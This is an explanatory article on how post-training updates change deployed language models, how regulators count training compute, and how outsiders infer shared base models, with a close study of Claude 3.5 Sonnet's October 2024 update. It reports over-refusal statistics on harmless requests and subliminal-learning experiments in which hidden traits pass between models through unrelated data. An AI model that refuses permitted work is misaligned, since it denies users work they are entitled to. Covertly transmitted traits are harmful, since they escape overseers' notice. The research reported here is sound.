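# How deployed AI models gain capability through post-training updates, and how regulation treats the change

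## What is a base model, and what does a post-training update change?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the largest training run, a developer trains the network to predict text. The resulting network is the base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation or works through a mathematics problem step by step. A developer can repeat post-training on the same base model months after the first release. A post-training update is a release whose weights differ from those of an earlier release because of new post-training.

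Post-training updates can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others, and developers sometimes release the updated model under the old name. Laws on advanced AI tend to classify models by how they were trained, especially by the amount of computation used, which the developer knows before the first release.

### From raw text to assistant

The large commercial developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, so the stages of training are easy to see in its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for each.

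Pretraining starts with random weights and gives each one its first useful value. The network predicts the next token at every position in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and updates all the weights, starting from their pretrained values. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question-answering, then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training.

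Post-training of the Olmo 3 "Think" models, the ones that reason at length before answering, then went through three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model worked examples and trains it to reproduce them. It changes most of the weights by a measurable amount.
- Preference training gives the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. It changes a minority of the weights.
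- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets the model attempt a problem, has a program check the result, and makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more probable. It also leaves most weights where they were.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which in the paper includes preference training, left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 base into the reasoning model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, 86% of the weights were unchanged. The paper counts a weight as unchanged if it differs by no more than 0.00001, so some of these weights may have moved very slightly. The weights that did change were scattered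 through nearly every part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that these sparse updates produce large gains, so a small share of changed weights does not imply a small change in the model.

Researchers do not agree on where mid-training belongs. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter. *OctoThinker* (2025) gives a similar account and traces the word to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, by Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), treats it as a separate stage that raises chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping general ability intact. The Olmo team classes it as part of base training, but Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo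 3, counts it as post-training in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, where the word covers everything after most of pretraining is finished. When the head of a laboratory says that a new model's gains came mostly "from post-training", they may be including mid-training.

### Four changes that all go by the name of "update"

Developers can make many products from one base model. From the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base, the institute made a Think model and an Instruct model, which answers directly and briefly. After releasing the Think model, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. The result, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is a post-training update in the strict sense, because the additional training changed the model's weights while the base stayed the same.

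Suppose the team had gone back to the end of pretraining, mid-trained the model on a new selection of mathematics and code, and then repeated the post-training. Users would still have seen a new version with better scores. This is a borderline case because definitions of mid-training differ on whether the base model would be the same. The distinction matters in practice because mid-training uses far more data than most post-training and can add knowledge as well as adjust how the model uses it.

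A developer can also put a new base behind an old name. OpenAI offers programmers a model name, "chat-latest", that refers to whatever model ChatGPT users currently get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company changed the model behind that name in June, August, October and November 2026. Over the same months, the model it recommended for production work went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then to GPT-6 and the GPT-6.2 family. OpenAI did not state in those entries what it had trained or from which base, so any of the four changes might have been a light retraining or a different network.

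Sometimes an update leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists parts of the service that the company may change around a fixed model: the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the logic that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The differences can be larger. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In November it released "healthcare configurations", which pair existing models with a harness (the software around a model, such as its prompts and tools) for clinical questions.

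Changes of this last sort can matter as much as training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on many benchmarks as much as a ninefold increase in training computation would have. They worked from other people's published results and do not claim high confidence in any single figure. They call all such improvements "post-training enhancements", a term that covers prompts and tools as well as fine-tuning and is therefore much broader than "post-training update".

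### Snapshots and moving names

A snapshot is one fixed set of released weights. Developers have usually identified each snapshot by a date. For example, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot of 22 October 2024. The name Claude 3.5 Sonnet had previously referred to a snapshot from June of that year. A lineage is the chain of snapshots that descend from one base model.

An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and the developer can change which snapshot it points to. According to OpenAI's documentation of late 2023, which a user copied into the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to a June snapshot, and OpenAI planned to point it to a November snapshot from 11 December. A company whose software requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" would get different weights from that date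 without changing its own code. OpenAI had announced the switch, but the name would stay the same.

Anthropic has also used aliases, which it typically moves to a new snapshot within a week of release, according to its *Models overview*. In *all models*, it recommends that customers name an exact snapshot in production. An alias does not always point to the newest version. A list that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* shows "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released another in November 2024.

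A date in a model's name used to be a fair sign that the name referred to a fixed snapshot rather than an alias, but Claude model names have carried no date since the 4.6 generation. Although "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias, Anthropic says it is a single fixed snapshot and that any updated version will get a new name. People who use a chat application rather than the programming interface mostly see a product name and no snapshot. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes of 28 May that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant, and the model kept the same name.

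### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability drift is the change, up or down, in what successive snapshots from one base *can* do, as distinct from what they tend to do. A snapshot that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and one that gives a one-line answer to a hard problem may solve it when told to take its time. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or a little training. A test score records behaviour under one set-up, so a rise or fall between two snapshots may reflect a new ability, a lost one, or a change in what the model tends to do.

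A model can contain information that its answers use poorly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal activity while they read. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, so the relevant information was present inside the networks, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

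Post-training made those answers worse on average. Laubrock measured them with d′, a statistic for how well a judge tells two classes apart regardless of bias towards one answer, and it fell by 0.34. On a different task, several base models answered badly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could read the truth from their internal activity almost perfectly. Post-training repaired those answers. From the scores alone, the models would appear to have lost one ability and gained another. In Laubrock's interpretation, post-training had mainly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer, though in several cases the representation changed too.

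These are narrow judgements in fairly small models, and they do not settle whether post-training can also create abilities that the base model lacked, which researchers still dispute. But they do explain why people can care about different things in the same update. A customer wants to know how the new snapshot will behave in ordinary use, while someone worried about misuse wants to know what a determined user could get out of it. For the second purpose, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning the model to bring out its full capabilities.

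### Why regulators count operations

Testing for capability is slow and open to argument, so most regulators have settled on something easier to measure, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 processor can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week (604,800 seconds). Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives an upper limit for a week-long training run. Real training falls well short of the limit; the Olmo team reached roughly 41% of its chips' theoretical speed with the 32-billion-parameter model.

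Training compute can also be estimated without hardware records. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times as much.

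The case for using this number rests partly on scaling laws, the observation that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. These relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, suitable only for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They prefer it to the alternatives because it is easy to calculate, because a developer cannot easily cut it without getting a weaker model, and because outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Using it also spares small firms, since only rich ones can afford the largest training runs.

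The main advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that developers can estimate it before they train a model, when there is nothing yet to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining.

There is less agreement on whether to count later training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, later stages used comparatively little compute, and measuring again for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. A year later Heim co-wrote the Commission study, which recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's weights. The study was interpreting a law that refers to "cumulative" computation,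 so the two positions do not directly contradict each other. The technology had also changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have both become more important relative to pretraining. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to the computation used while answering. Erben and colleagues add a problem that no counting formula can solve: developers, OpenAI in particular, now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

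A hypothetical developer pretrains a base model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a legal threshold of 10²⁵, and releases it as an assistant in January. Over the next year, the developer retrains the assistant three times from the same base, using another 1% of the original compute each time and pointing the same alias at the new version. By December, the customer is using the fourth snapshot, which solves twice as many programming tasks as the first. A regulator who adds the compute from every update gets a total of 9.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. The model's legal class still rests on an estimate that the developer could have made before the first snapshot.

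## Which successive products were built on the same base?

A difference between two releases counts as capability drift only if both were built on the same base. Anyone can check this for Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute published the intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models private, so outsiders must infer which releases share a base from company statements, product details such as price, and experiments on the models' output.

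GPT-4o (May 2024) almost certainly has a different base from GPT-4 (March 2023), although a common account of OpenAI's history treats these two models and GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) as one base that the company kept retraining. If so, post-training alone does not explain the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

### GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it wrote in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that it had "trained a single new model end-to-end across text, vision, and audio". GPT-4o did in one network what ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had done with three models in sequence: one transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third turned the reply into sound.

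That wording doesn't quite rule out an older base, because a team can begin an end-to-end training run from weights it already has. GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, makes this unlikely. A language model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so if the vocabulary changes, much of what the network has learned about its inputs no longer applies. The new tokenizer splits a sample greeting in Gujarati into 33 tokens instead of 145, and the English version into 24 instead of 27. Yao, writing on a personal blog, repeated the conclusion many readers drew at the time, that a new tokenizer means a new pretrained model. The inference is strong but not conclusive, since engineers can swap a tokenizer and keep training until the network recovers.

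A matching tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base. OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, lists the same tokenizer for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were different networks, so the match does not show that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo shared a base.

GPT-4o was also twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and half the price. A smaller network could explain this, but so could better engineering, since OpenAI said it had spent two years on efficiency "at every layer of the stack". The case for a new base therefore rests mostly on the company's statement and the tokenizer, and the price adds a little to it.

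It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo was built on the same base as GPT-4. Turbo had a later knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data ends), accepted longer inputs and cost less. A new, smaller base would explain all three changes, but so would further training of the old base on newer and longer documents, combined with cheaper ways of running it. Without better evidence, a gain from GPT-4 to Turbo can't be assumed to be the effect of post-training.

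The March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, which OpenAI sold under one name, are a safer example of a shared base because they came out three months apart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that pretraining often takes months on tens of thousands of chips. A short interval between releases therefore makes reuse of the base more likely, though a developer may have started the next pretraining run before the first release. The same reasoning applies to the GPT-4o snapshots of May, August and November 2024.

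### What cutoffs and prices reveal

*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a 2025 analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to work out how OpenAI's models are related. The group considers a shared base very unlikely when two models have different knowledge cutoffs, and it takes similar prices as a sign that two models are probably similar in size.

From these clues, the group guesses that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 was built on GPT-4o, and that the two models OpenAI called o3 had different bases. OpenAI showed the first o3 in December 2024 and released the second in April 2025. Their test scores differed substantially, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark confirmed that they were different models. The group suggests that the December version was built on GPT-4o and was too expensive to sell, and that OpenAI then trained the cheaper GPT-4.1 to reason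 and released the result as o3.

The group guessed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had separate bases, but it was probably wrong because it relied on the cutoff method. Michelle Pokrass, who worked on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, said on the Unsupervised Learning podcast in 2025 that the full-sized GPT-4.1 was a "mid-train", which she also called a freshness update, while the mini and nano versions were new pretraining runs. So for the full-sized model, OpenAI continued training an older pretrained network on more recent data, which moved the cutoff without a new base. Pokrass did not name the older network in that remark, but GPT-4o's is the obvious candidate.

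The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that a developer might continue pretraining on fresh data, and that it would count the result as effectively a new base. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether mid-training produces a new base. Either way, GPT-4.1's improvement over GPT-4o combines the effects of mid-training and post-training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate them.

Equal cutoffs can also mislead, because a developer can pretrain two different networks on data that ends on the same day. Some analysts on AI forums have therefore looked for more detailed evidence. They ask each model when various people died and plot the share of correct answers by month of death. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share a dip in late 2023, about where the original pretraining data would have thinned out before the refresh began. GPT-5.2 lacks the dip. The curves suggest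 that the first four models share a base and that GPT-5.2 has a different one, but they also depend on how willing a model is to give a date, which post-training can change.

Price is also an unreliable sign of whether two products share a base. Latent Space's *GPT 4.1 the new OpenAI workhorse* notes that GPT-4.1 was cheaper than GPT-4o, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The price fell even though the base probably stayed the same. The base can also change without a change in price. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic sometimes finds it can make a better pretrained model of the same size and shape as the last one. Such a model could cost the same to run, in which case outsiders could not detect the new base from its price.

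### A test that uses hidden traits

Cloud and colleagues found a stranger kind of evidence in a fine-tuning experiment. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student acquired the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. They called this effect subliminal learning. It occurred as long as the teacher and student shared a base, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which restates the result.

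The proposed explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with identical weights. Training the teacher to prefer owls shifts its weights slightly in one direction, which affects all its output, including the numbers. Training the student on that output tends to shift its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. If the student started with different weights, the same shift would not have the same effect, and the numbers should teach it little about owls.

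Cloud and colleagues mostly found no transfer between different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, as each showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal after training on numbers the other had generated. The researchers cited Pokrass's interview for the likely reason, which is that the two models share a base. Among OpenAI's products, this shared base has the strongest evidence, because her account and the experiment both support it.

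Newer work weakens the test somewhat. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small open models whose histories are public. This made it possible to choose pairs that shared their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. For each pair, the paper measured how much the student's probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

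When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the student beat every control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When they had the same random starting weights but a different data order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When they shared neither starting weights nor data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, although one run reached 61 points. Results were less clear for OLMo, a second family of models. The median increase was 2.1 points for pairs that shared only their starting weights and 2.5 points for pairs that shared neither starting weights nor training data.

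So a trait can pass between unrelated models, though usually much more weakly, and a positive result alone does not establish a shared base. A negative result is also inconclusive, because Tang and colleagues found that some checkpoints transmit preferences well but acquire them poorly, so swapping teacher and student can change the outcome. In the commercial case, transfer worked in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but failed between most other pairs, a pattern that weak transfer between unrelated models does not explain well. However, Tang and colleagues worked with tiny base models, so their percentages may not hold for large assistants.

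The experiment also used particular snapshots. OpenAI could have moved GPT-4o to a refreshed network between May 2024 and the test. If so, the result would link GPT-4.1 to the later GPT-4o and not necessarily to the original version.

Researchers have designed other tests of descent, but most require help from the developer. *Stemma* (2026) needs the original model's raw scores for each possible next token. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs the training data, which the paper acknowledges companies may be reluctant to disclose. An outsider could run the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which sends the same prompts to two models and counts how often their output tokens agree. It then compares that rate with how often one of the two agrees with a set of control models. The controls should be as specialised as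 the models being tested, because two models that specialise in French-language Python code, for example, will agree often whether or not they are related.

### GPT-5 and its successors

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the AI Futures Project expected it to be GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with much more post-training. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the group estimated that it was about five times the size of GPT-4o.

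The guess now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because experiments at GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and computation than the company could spare. Epoch does not identify the smaller model. The forum analysts' curves are consistent with a model from GPT-4o's pretraining run, refreshed for GPT-4.1 and perhaps again for GPT-5, but they are the only evidence for this hypothesis, and they are indirect.

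The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that no model between those two had a fully retrained base, which would extend the same base to GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. The claim can hold only for flagship models, because Pokrass described GPT-4.1 mini and nano, both released after GPT-4.5, as new pretraining runs.

The evidence for a shared base is weakest at GPT-5.2. Its listed cutoff is August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and its price per input token was 40% higher. These changes, and the missing dip in its recall of deaths, have persuaded some analysts that OpenAI pretrained a new network. Others think the company kept refreshing the old one. That would explain the later cutoff, and the price could have risen for commercial reasons, but the missing dip is harder to explain. GPT-5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 have the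 same cutoff, so they plausibly share a base.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, probably had a new base. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a beginning point" for a series of models in Kantrowitz's (2026) interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that it designed the model together with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and trained and served it on them. OpenAI also charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

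Speed and test scores don't reliably show whether a model has a new base. GPT-5.5 has one, but it produces each token only as quickly as GPT-5.4 does, and that is partly because a better way of dividing work among the computing cores inside each chip raised generation speed by more than 20%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. By contrast, Interconnects reports that the Allen Institute raised the average test score of OLMoE, one of its earlier open models, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

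Brockman's remark makes it plausible that later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were built on GPT-5.5's base. But he was describing a plan, which is not evidence about the weights of any particular successor.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after

The June and October 2024 snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may share a base. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* calls the October model an "upgraded version" and gives both snapshots the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model described in the same document, has a cutoff of July 2024, so Anthropic had more recent data but did not use it to move Sonnet's cutoff. This fits a post-training update well, but it does not rule out a second pretraining run on the same data.

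Amodei came close to answering the question on Hard Fork's *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), in the week that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interconnects reports him as saying that most of the improvement in "3.6/3.7" came from post-training, and that a model with a bigger base was not far away ("3.6" was the popular nickname for the October 2024 snapshot). The remark implies that neither model had a bigger base than its predecessor, and that pretraining was not the main source of the gains.

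"Most" allows for exceptions, however, and Amodei may have been including mid-training. He had also given a different impression a few months earlier, when Fridman asked him shortly after the October release what explained the new Sonnet's leap in programming. Amodei answered that the improvement was "across the board", in pretraining as well as post-training. His answer moved between the original 3.5 Sonnet and the upgrade, so he may have meant the progress of the whole 3.5 generation. If he meant only the October snapshot, his answer conflicts with the simplest reading of the later remark.

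The October snapshot could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. According to the transcript in *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024), Amodei also said that this took fairly little additional training, because Claude could already interpret images and a strong pretrained model makes such skills easier to add. The upgrade's most noticeable new feature therefore did not need a new base. A shared base remains the best explanation for the June and October snapshots, and a likely one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

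Version numbers do not show whether the lineage extends to Claude 4.x and 5.x. Amodei told Fridman that model names do not work like software versions, because developers change different parts of a model at different times and a better pretrained network may look just like the old one from outside. The names Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggest a minor revision, but Anthropic could have either retrained one base or replaced it.

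| Pair of releases | Main evidence | Same base? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 snapshots | One name, three months apart | Likely, on thin evidence |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Same tokenizer, but later cutoff and lower price | Open |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | OpenAI's "single new model" statement; new tokenizer | Almost certainly not |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 snapshots | One name, short intervals | Likely, on thin evidence |
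| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Pokrass's account; traits transfer both ways | Probably, with mid-training in between |
| GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions | Pokrass's account | No |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Cutoff and price, as read by AI Futures Project | Fairly likely |
| GPT-4.1 and the released o3 | Cutoff and price, as read by AI Futures Project | Possible |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Epoch AI's argument from training compute | Probably not |
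| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Similar recall curves; The Next Web's report | Possible |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | The Next Web's report, against changes in cutoff, price and recall | Disputed |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Same cutoff; The Next Web's report | Fairly likely |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | The Next Web's report; Brockman's remark; higher price | Probably not |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 snapshots | Same cutoff; Amodei's 2025 remark, against his 2024 answer | Likely |
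| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Amodei's 2025 remark | Likely, perhaps with mid-training |

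## How much did Claude 3.5 Sonnet change in October 2024?

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic replaced the June snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a new version at the same price and, by its own account, the same speed. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic claimed improvements in all areas, with the largest in coding.

This update is easier to study than most commercial updates because Anthropic published the old and new scores side by side and three outside organisations tested both snapshots. The two snapshots probably share a base model, so the differences between them are a reasonable but uncertain measure of what retraining did.

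### Anthropic's scores

The figures below come from the model card addendum that Anthropic published with the upgrade. A model card is a document that describes a model's tests and risks.

| Test | What the model has to do | June | October | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real reported problems in open-source Python projects | 33.4% | 49.0% | +15.6 |
| Internal agentic coding test | Fix a bug or add a feature, given a plain-language description | 64% | 78% | +14 |
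| TAU-bench, airline | Serve simulated airline customers while following company policy | 36.0% | 46.0% | +10.0 |
| MATH | Solve mathematics problems | 71.1% | 78.3% | +7.2 |
| TAU-bench, retail | Serve simulated shop customers while following company policy | 62.6% | 69.2% | +6.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Solve problems from a hard US high-school competition | 9.6% | 16.0% | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 59.4% | 65.0% | +5.6 |
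| MMLU, with five examples in the prompt | Answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0 |
| DocVQA | Answer questions about images of documents | 95.2% | 94.2% | −1.0 |

The top three rows are agentic tasks, in which the model repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a copy of a software project from just before its programmers fixed a particular problem. It can read files, edit them and run code until it submits a fix or reaches a limit on total text. The benchmark then runs the tests that accompanied the programmers' own solution, which the model has not seen. The updated model solved 245 of the 500 problems, up from 167.

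The October update added more points on SWE-bench Verified than the previous step in Anthropic's range, from Claude 3 Opus to the June Sonnet, which Anthropic had sold as a new model. That earlier step added 11.2 points. On most other tests the October update added less than the earlier step: 7.2 points against 11.0 on MATH, 5.6 against 9.0 on GPQA Diamond, and 6.6 against 17.5 on the retail half of TAU-bench.

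SWE-bench scores also depend on the harness. Anthropic ran all its models with the same short prompt and the same two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, so a change of harness does not explain the rise. But its engineers designed that harness for the October snapshot, and the June snapshot might have scored somewhat higher with one designed for it.

### Why the agentic scores rose most

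Long tasks magnify small improvements in per-step reliability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 54%.

Real agents can also recover from a wrong step, and the October snapshot seems to have been better at this. Anthropic's engineers read through its SWE-bench attempts and found that it corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where older models had repeated the same mistake. It also kept its lead on TAU-bench under stricter scoring, which credits a task only if the model succeeds in every one of up to eight attempts.

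MMLU, by contrast, mostly tests facts that a model learns in pretraining. The update didn't move the knowledge cutoff, and there is no reason to expect a few months of extra training in behaviour and skills to teach a model much more law or anatomy. The MMLU result is weak evidence for this, however, because a model that already scores 88.7% has little room to improve. On MMLU Pro, a harder version, the score rose from 75.1% to 78.0%.

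Measuring gains by the share of errors removed also changes their ranking. The October snapshot eliminated 23% of the June snapshot's failures on SWE-bench Verified and 25% on MATH. By this measure, mathematics improved as much as software engineering, and the pattern is better described as a gain in multi-step work of any kind, with or without tools.

People who chatted with the model noticed less of a change. Anthropic asked raters to compare the two snapshots, with 50% meaning no preference. The October snapshot won 61% of comparisons on document analysis and 58% on creative writing, but only 52% on coding, 51% on following precise instructions and 48% on multilingual tasks. A company running it as a programming agent had a much better product, even though someone who asked it for a short function might have seen no difference.

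### Using a computer

The most noticeable addition was computer use, which Anthropic released as an experimental feature. In Anthropic's test on OSWorld, a collection of everyday tasks in desktop and web applications, the October snapshot completed 14.9% of the tasks using only screenshots. The next-best system had scored 7.8%, and people scored 72.36%.

Those runs used the standard limit of 15 steps. When Anthropic raised the limit to 50 and improved the prompt, the same weights scored 22%. A tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated the score the model could reach by about a third.

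Anthropic did not publish an OSWorld score for the June snapshot, so the size of the gain is unknown. It is also hard to tell whether the gain is a new ability or better access to an old one, because Amodei said the feature took little extra training.

### What the model would refuse

The update also changed which requests the model refused. Anthropic tested this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

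| Test of refusals | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic WildChat requests correctly refused | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Harmless WildChat requests wrongly refused | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmless XSTest questions wrongly refused | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The October snapshot failed to refuse 10.8% of WildChat's toxic requests, up from 3.6% for the June one. It also refused about half as many of WildChat's harmless requests, although it refused more of the XSTest questions. Anthropic's specialists, who tried to provoke harmful answers in six languages, judged the October snapshot slightly safer overall. Both findings can be right, because many of WildChat's toxic requests are crude but not dangerous, and the specialists concentrated on subjects such as election integrity and violent extremism.

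This can distort a capability test, though none of it counts as capability drift. In its June *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic warned that refusals may make a model look less capable than it is, and described using internal techniques to get answers the released model would have withheld. Without such precautions, a snapshot that refuses less could score higher on a test of hazardous capabilities without being more capable.

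### The joint government test

Before the release, Anthropic gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, access to a version of the new model for a limited period. Each institute ran its own tests, and for comparison they also tested the June snapshot, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview on many of the same tasks. The institutes summarised the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

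In most of the tasks, the model worked as an agent inside an isolated virtual machine with a command line, a Python interpreter and tools for editing files. Staff first tested the prompts and tools on separate practice tasks and fixed whatever was holding the models back. They tuned the set-up for both Claude snapshots, so the comparison between old and new is fairer than in Anthropic's SWE-bench runs, though the comparison with the OpenAI models is less fair.

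The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private so that no developer could have trained on the answers. Experts graded each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years' experience in the field. The cyber scores are pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying.

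The comparison of the two snapshots, from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, was mixed:

| Test | Size | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, non-expert level (pass@10) | 29 tasks | 82% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level (pass@10) | 14 tasks | 29% | 36% |
| US cyber, Cybench (pass@10) | 40 tasks | 35% | 32.5% |
| UK general reasoning | 6 groups of tasks | 29% | 47% |
| UK software engineering | 6 groups of tasks | 64% | 66% |
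| UK machine learning | 2 groups of tasks | 0% | 5% |
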